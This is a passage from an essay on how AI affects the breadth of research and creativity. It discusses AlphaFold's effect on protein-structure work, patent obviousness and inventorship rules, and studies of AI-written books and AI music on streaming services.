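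Mohnen and Gans's conflict with Sun and colleagues is more serious, because both studied new structures. Part of the conflict comes from how they define novelty. A protein that shares 60% of its amino acids with a solved one counts as novel under the 70% rule, but Mohnen and Gans put proteins into the same family if they share at least 50%. Both results could be true if laboratories turned to moderately unfamiliar proteins while avoiding very unfamiliar ones. Mohnen and Gans's finding that first structures moved closer to solved proteins fits this explanation.

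The comparisons also differ. Suppose the novel share falls by 1.2 points a year, from 60% in 2017 to 55.2% in 2021, and then stays level. The average after 2021 is 2.4 points lower than the average for 2017 to 2021, so comparing averages shows a fall, but comparing the later share with a continuation of the old trend shows a gain. Mohnen and Gans compare before with after, allowing for changes common to all proteins. If first structures were already declining faster among well-predicted proteins, as their test with the hypothetical 2016 release suggests, their estimate would attribute some of that earlier decline to AlphaFold.

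The continuation of an earlier decline can't fully explain the fall in first structures. Such a decline should have been visible sooner, but in Mohnen and Gans's year-by-year estimates the fall becomes statistically clear only in 2023.

Mohnen and Gans can't detect an effect that AlphaFold had on all proteins equally, because they measure only the difference between well-predicted and badly predicted ones. Sun and colleagues can't separate AlphaFold's effect from those of other changes at the same time, such as laboratories reopening after the pandemic or the arrival of other AI models for proteins. Neither study settles whether AlphaFold has made structural biology as a whole more or less adventurous. There is better evidence that it led other biologists to study neglected proteins, because two groups found this effect using different data.

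### Where a tool helps most

According to a simple theory from Sun and colleagues, whether a tool widens research depends less on its average accuracy than on which projects it helps most. Suppose a familiar project is worth 1 and succeeds 80% of the time, while an unfamiliar one is worth 4 and succeeds 15% of the time. Their expected values are 0.8 and 0.6, so a researcher who can do only one chooses the familiar project. If a tool raises their chances of success to 88% and 30%, the expected values become 0.88 and 1.2, and the researcher switches to the unfamiliar project. If the tool instead raises only the familiar project's chance, to 96%, the researcher has even more reason to choose the familiar project.

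Hill and Stein give molecular replacement as an example of a tool that helps mainly with the familiar. It speeds up X-ray crystallography by starting from the known structure of a similar protein, so it used to help little if nobody had solved one. AlphaFold's predictions can now serve as the starting point instead. They report that for proteins with no measurable resemblance to any solved one, the share of X-ray structures that relied on molecular replacement rose by 21 percentage points, from just under half.

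AlphaFold differs from the AI in Gans's first model, although he used it as an example there. That AI helps with a question only if known answers lie on both sides of it and are close enough together. Gans's later study with Mohnen found that the share of a protein AlphaFold predicts well is almost unrelated to the protein's distance from the nearest solved one. If laboratories did become less adventurous, the cause was probably their incentives rather than a distance beyond which AlphaFold stops working.

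### Evidence from other sciences

AlphaFold is unusual because its predictions are free, cover almost every known protein and come with confidence scores. Many AI tools work best where data are plentiful, which pulls research towards well-studied questions. Economists call this the streetlight effect, after the joke about a drunk who looks for his lost keys under a lamp because the light is better there.

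Hao, Xu, Li and Evans published the broadest evidence of narrowing in *Nature* in 2026. According to Bazzichi and colleagues, Hao's team analysed natural science papers from 1980 to 2025 and found that scientists who use AI publish 3.02 times as many papers as those who don't, while the range of topics narrowed by 4.63%.

The first number doesn't show that adopting AI triples a scientist's output, because productive researchers with large laboratories may adopt new tools earlier, and some fields both publish more and use more AI. The second is a small contraction, which needn't slow progress if each topic now advances faster. In Bazzichi and colleagues' model, too, knowledge can grow faster while firms reach less far. But if the contraction continued for decades, it would be a reason to expect ideas to get harder to find.

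The period they cover also ends before the mathematical results of 2026, and for most of it researchers were using older kinds of AI, such as programs that classify images or fit patterns to data. A language model that can discuss any field may have a different effect. A chemist could use it to find useful work in geology, or thousands of chemists could get the same suggestion from it.

### Who pays for remote discoveries

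Mohnen and Gans are most concerned about the effect on later AI systems. AlphaFold learned from structures that laboratories had deposited over half a century. If its success leads laboratories to deposit fewer structures from unknown protein families, the next system will have more data about familiar proteins and less about unfamiliar ones.

A laboratory has little reason to take this into account, because most of the benefit goes to others. Suppose a follow-up experiment is worth 5 to a laboratory and adds 2 to the value of future AI systems, while a structure from an unknown family is worth 3 to the laboratory and adds 10. If the laboratory receives a tenth of the value it adds to future systems, the follow-up is worth 5.2 to it and the structure 4. It will choose the follow-up, although the structure is worth 13 to society rather than 7. Laboratories could make this mistake without AI,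 but AI makes it more likely by raising the value of follow-ups.

The follow-ups are still useful, because AlphaFold 3 and similar models lack structures of proteins in new shapes and bound to other molecules. Mohnen and Gans argue that the number of new structures is a poor guide to how much new ground those structures cover, not that the change makes future systems worse overall.

Funders have paid directly for remote structures before. In the 2000s, the US National Institutes of Health supported the Protein Structure Initiative, which chose targets from large families that had no known structure, whether or not anyone had an immediate use for them. Fewer than 3% of its targets led to a structure in the public archive, and those structures cost between $66,000 and $138,000 each. Mohnen and Gans estimate that an ordinary structure costs between $100,000 and $300,000. Structures from unfamiliar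 families were therefore no more expensive, although the proteins that remain unsolved today are probably harder.

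## What patents and creative markets reward

The Protein Structure Initiative paid for unfamiliar results by choosing its targets in advance. Patents and markets reward work after it is made, and only some of it. Patent law has an explicit rule for deciding which combinations of old things deserve a reward, so it is a useful check on premise 3. Markets have no such rule, but AI has added many new works to the book and music markets since 2023. Sales of those works show what buyers will pay for them, which bears on premise 4.

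### A pedal and a battery

The main tests for a patent are novelty and non-obviousness. An invention lacks novelty if a single earlier source, such as an article or a product on sale, already contains all of its elements. Describing it in different words does not make it new, so echo counting would fail the novelty test even if a patent could cover a mere calculation.

Changing one element of an existing invention is enough to pass the novelty test, so the harder question is usually whether the change would have been obvious to a person of ordinary skill in the field. American courts once looked for a "flash of creative genius" instead. Cuntz, Fink and Stamm (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property*, note that Congress replaced that standard with the obviousness test in 1952, which made it easier to patent the results of routine research in large laboratories.

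*KSR International Co. v. Teleflex Inc.* (2007), the leading US Supreme Court case on patenting combinations, concerned an accelerator pedal. Some cars have adjustable pedals that a short driver can move closer. In older cars the pedal pulls a cable that opens the throttle, while in newer cars a sensor sends the pedal's position to a computer. Steven Engelgau had patented an adjustable pedal with a sensor on a pivot that stays still when the driver moves the pedal. Teleflex, which held the licence, sued its competitor KSR for selling a similar pedal.

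All the parts already existed. An earlier patent described an adjustable pedal with a fixed pivot, and Chevrolet sold trucks with ready-made sensors next to the pivot. Another patent warned against putting the sensor on the footpad, where movement would wear out the wires. Carmakers were switching to computer-controlled throttles, so a pedal designer had good reason to add a sensor, and the fixed pivot was the natural place for it because it didn't move. The justices unanimously found the combination obvious, reasoning that joining familiar elements by known methods probably deserves no patent if the results are predictable. They rejected a lower court's demand for evidence that somebody had suggested the combination, because skilled people have "ordinary creativity."

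The ruling contrasts the pedal with a battery that Bert Adams invented in the 1940s. Its electrodes were magnesium and cuprous chloride, and it used water where other batteries used acid. These materials were familiar too, but the technical literature warned against such electrodes. Government experts at first doubted that the battery worked, but it performed unexpectedly well, and the Court upheld the patent in 1966.

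Premise 3 in its plain form therefore conflicts with patent law. Both inventions were recombinations, and the Supreme Court said that discoveries "almost of necessity will be combinations" of things already known. The two inventions differed in whether a skilled person could have predicted the result. A defender of premise 3 could therefore count a combination as genuine innovation only if its success would have surprised people in the field. This definition is better than most, but some AI results would meet it. Number theorists had expected a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis to need new concepts, much as researchers had warned against Adams's electrodes in the literature.

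The definition also makes premise 4 false. General Motors chose KSR to supply pedals for its trucks, so an obvious combination can be worth a lot of money. A new idea also isn't necessarily valuable, since most of the patents that started new topics in Kaplan and Vakili's study were not among the most cited.

### When every skilled person has AI

The person of ordinary skill has whatever tools are ordinary in the field when the inventor applies for the patent. If those tools include a model that predicts which combinations will work, more results become predictable and fewer qualify for a patent. Cuntz and colleagues mention the extreme case in a footnote, where AI itself counts as the person of ordinary skill and its inventions can't be patented because they are obvious.

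Protein design shows how hard this could be to apply. Under the KSR ruling, if a field offers a limited number of identified, predictable solutions and trying them leads to the expected success, the result probably took only ordinary skill. Nobody could predict which of GPT-6.2's new proteins would bind their targets, but with a success rate of about one in nine, some were likely to. A court might therefore uphold a patent if it considers only the particular molecule, but not if it considers the whole search that produced it. The statute gives some support to considering only the molecule, because under it, the way an invention was made doesn't count against its patentability.

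The economic consequences of refusing patents depend on what remains to be done after the idea. Cuntz and colleagues point out that if AI did all the inventing and nothing else cost anything, refusing patents would do no harm, because nobody would need an incentive. But with drugs such as rentosertib, most of the work comes after the idea. If a court held a molecule obvious because any chemist's software would have suggested it, a company would have less reason to pay for the trials. American law already partly addresses this problem with a protection that rewards the testing more than the idea. For five years after a new drug's approval, regulators generally won't accept an application for a generic copy, whether or not the drug has a patent.

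### Who can be an inventor

Even a surprising invention needs a human inventor to get an American patent. In 2022 a federal appeals court ruled against Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist who had named his AI system, DABUS, as the inventor on his applications. On 28 November 2025, the US Patent and Trademark Office's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) replaced the office's February 2024 guidance.

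The 2024 guidance borrowed a test that courts use to decide which members of a team are joint inventors, and used it to judge whether a person working with AI had contributed enough. Under the new guidance, this test applies only among people. AI is treated as a tool, like laboratory equipment or a research database, even when it generates ideas. Someone who works alone with AI is the inventor if they conceived the invention, meaning they had a definite idea of the whole thing, clear enough that others with ordinary skill could make it. A general goal or a research plan isn't enough.

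Suppose a chemist wants to block a certain enzyme, has no molecule in mind, and gets one from a model. The chemist can then describe the molecule exactly, but it isn't clear that understanding a molecule the model proposed counts as conceiving it. Under the USPTO's 2024 guidance, merely recognising the value of an AI's output was not necessarily enough. The replacement guidance has no specific rule for this case, and examiners will seldom raise the question because the USPTO generally presumes that the people named on an application are the real inventors.

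Rich and Borella (2025) attribute the new guidance to a change of administration, since it rests on the same court decisions as the old guidance. It was still current in March 2026, when Garg and Chagoya Cortés (2026) explained it to patent professionals in *USPTO Issues New Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions (November 2025)*. None of these rules depends on whether AI can be original. An AI system could produce something as surprising as Adams's battery, and the result might still get no patent because no person had conceived it.

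### Better stories that are more alike

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, had 293 people each write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. They randomly assigned each writer to one of three groups: no AI help, the option to ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence idea, or the option to ask for up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing who had been offered help.

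Access to five ideas raised the stories' ratings for novelty by 8.1% and for usefulness by 9.0%, while access to one idea raised them by 5.4% and 3.7%. Usefulness included how likely a publisher would be to develop the story into a book. Almost all the benefit went to people who scored low on the Divergent Association Task, which asks people to list unrelated nouns. With five ideas, their stories gained 10.7% in novelty and were about as good as those of the high scorers, who gained almost nothing.

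Doshi and Hauser also used embeddings to measure how close each story was to the average of the others in its group, on a scale from 0 to 100. Access to one AI idea moved stories 0.87 points closer to the average, and access to five moved them 0.72 points. Scores for stories by unaided writers spanned only 8.1 points, so each shift is about a tenth of that range. Each writer is better off using AI, but readers as a group get a narrower choice. The raters couldn't notice this because each read only six stories.

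All the writers had the same model, which is now obsolete, so the experiment may exaggerate how similar people's work becomes when they use different tools in their own ways. *Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI*, a study of image makers, found that AI users contributed new ideas faster than non-users after Stable Diffusion, a free image generator, came out. After Midjourney, a commercial generator, came out, a small group contributed most of the new ideas at first, but the contributors later became more varied.

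### More books, and some better ones

New e-books on Amazon rose from about 100,000 a month in 2020–22 to more than 300,000 by late 2025. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, ran AI detection software on more than 50,000 titles. The software detected AI use in almost none of the books from 2022, 30% of those from 2023 and more than 60% during 2025, according to Conversable Economist's *How is AI affecting the quantity and quality of new books* (2026). Books with detected AI text had fewer readers and lower ratings on average.

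More books can still help readers when the average book gets worse. Suppose quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, and that the number of books triples while their average quality falls from 50 to 47:

| | 1,000 books, average 50 | 3,000 books, average 47 |
|---|---|---|
| Best book | 82 | 82 |
| 100th best | 63 | 65 |
| 500th best | 50 | 57 |

*How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (NBER, 2026) reports no significant change in the quality of the top 100 new titles in each category and month, but an improvement in those ranked below them. This suggests that people who read widely have more decent books to choose from, even if the best books are no better.

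Reimers and Waldfogel estimate that AI books raised consumer surplus, the value readers get beyond what they pay, by 7% in 2025. This figure depends heavily on their model of how readers choose books. In the January version of the paper, they projected an eventual gain of between a quarter and a half. Even the smaller estimate suggests that a flood of derivative work has some value.

Authors may see it differently. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, followed 14,419 mostly self-published novels released on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026. Those with more than 25% of their text flagged as AI made up 20% of titles but earned 11.3% of revenue. The number of titles selling each quarter grew 19.2-fold while revenue grew 8.9-fold, so revenue per selling title fell by more than half.

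That comparison overstates the problem. The sample contains only books released since January 2023, so its books get older on average over time, and most books sell best when they are new. A fairer comparison uses each book's revenue up to 90 days after release. By that measure, books with no detected AI text earned less in 2025 than in 2023 in seven of eight genres. The exception was fantasy and horror, where revenue per book rose 35% and AI text appeared latest and was least common. This is decent evidence that AI books reduce human authors' income, though the genres can differ in many other ways.

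Reimers and Waldfogel found that AI had not displaced authors who were active before language models. Both results can be true if those authors kept publishing but earned less from each book. Reimers and Waldfogel also studied e-books of all kinds, not only genre fiction.

Chakrabarty and colleagues also measured how derivative the bestsellers were by looking for runs of at least five words that appear in no more than five books in the Google Books index and nowhere in a very large sample of the web. Such runs covered 45.0% of the text in the 50 highest-earning novels with substantial AI text, compared with 37.7% in the top 50 with none and 19.1% in a set of novels that had won or been nominated for literary prizes. Among the AI novels, those that shared more rare phrases with earlier books also earned more. The measure can't show that anyone copied a particular book. Still, reuse evidently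 didn't put off readers of these genres, though prize juries seem to prefer novels with less of it.

### Songs with few listeners

In November 2025, the French music streaming service Deezer was receiving more than 50,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, about 34% of its uploads (Deezer, 2025). By June 2026 the number was nearly 90,000, more than half of all uploads on peak days (Deezer, *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads*, 2026). These figures imply that other uploads stayed at roughly 90,000 to 100,000 a day, so the AI tracks added to human uploads instead of replacing them.

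AI tracks attracted only 1–3% of streams, and up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025, typically played by software to collect royalties. If 85% is right for the whole year, genuine listening to AI tracks made up less than half a percent of all streams.

The small share of AI music on Deezer doesn't show that listeners dislike it. Deezer attributes the small share to its own policy of keeping AI tracks out of recommendations and playlists. In a survey it commissioned, 97% of people failed a blind test with two AI songs and one human one. If passing meant identifying all three correctly, they did worse than chance, since flipping a coin for each song would succeed one time in eight. Many of them probably mistook AI songs for human ones.

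### Hoel's supply paradox

In December 2023, the neuroscientist and essayist Erik Hoel anticipated much of this. He argued that AI learns best where examples are plentiful, which is where people already produce a lot at low cost. The easier it is to train an AI to do something, he wrote, "the less economically valuable that thing is" (quoted on the networking blog ipSpace, *Worth Reading*, 2023). This supply paradox would support premise 4 for a different reason, which is that AI's output would be worth little because it adds to what is already abundant, whether or not it is original.

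Rohit Krishnan, another essayist, replied in Strange Loop Canon's *Disruption starts at the margins, but doesn't stop there* that demand isn't fixed. Just over a century ago, people spent almost twice as large a share of their income on food as they do now. Food became cheaper but kept its value, and people spent the savings on other things. Krishnan also doubted that the number of examples determines what AI does well, since language models had trained on far more scientific text than sonnets but wrote abstracts no better than they wrote sonnets.

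Krishnan's first point is the stronger one, and the book market supports it: revenue per title fell while readers gained. His second has held up well in software, where plentiful examples didn't make new programs cheap. Companies paid programmers well despite the enormous amount of public code, because a company usually needs a program that fits its own systems. AlphaFold is a further counterexample, since the structures it learned from were expensive to produce. AlphaProof generated most of its own examples with the help of a checker.

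The paradox is most convincing for genre novels and background music, where a new work competes with many similar ones for people's limited time, but it doesn't apply to proofs or proteins.

### What gains value when variants are cheap

If AI makes new variants nearly free, their price should fall and the value of whatever remains scarce should rise. What remains scarce is probably the work of selecting good variants, testing them and vouching for where they came from. The evidence for falling prices is fairly good, at least in genre fiction. The evidence on what becomes more valuable is mostly about how companies behave.

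Conversable Economist remarks that a wider choice of middling books is a modest gain for society if people can easily ignore the bad ones. Someone has to make that easy, and in music, streaming services are doing some of the filtering. Wendel's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026) reports that Deezer has excluded more than 42 million AI tracks from its recommendations and plans a switch that lets listeners hide AI music entirely. Deezer has also sold its detection software to other companies since January 2026, so some firms will pay for this kind of selection, but the sales also give Deezer a reason to emphasise the problem. Spotify has begun asking musicians to label AI songs and wants to confirm whether an artist's profile belongs to a real person, according to Fortune's *Spotify asks creators to label songs when they're AI-generated* (2026). The publisher Hachette cancelled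 a horror novel in 2026 after an analysis found that AI had written most of it.

Buyers say in surveys that they want AI work labelled, including 80% of Deezer's respondents. But none of the novels that Chakrabarty and colleagues studied disclosed whether they contained AI text, and people still bought them. Eight novels with substantial AI text, sold under one author name, brought in $1.7 million. Nobody has shown that these readers would have paid more for a human author, or that they would have stopped buying if they had known about the AI text.

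Selection and testing may also become less scarce, because AI can do some of both. Lean has already made formal proofs easy to check. In medicine, the clinical trial is still the scarce step, and a company that completes one successfully will probably keep most of the reward, even if it found the molecule easily.
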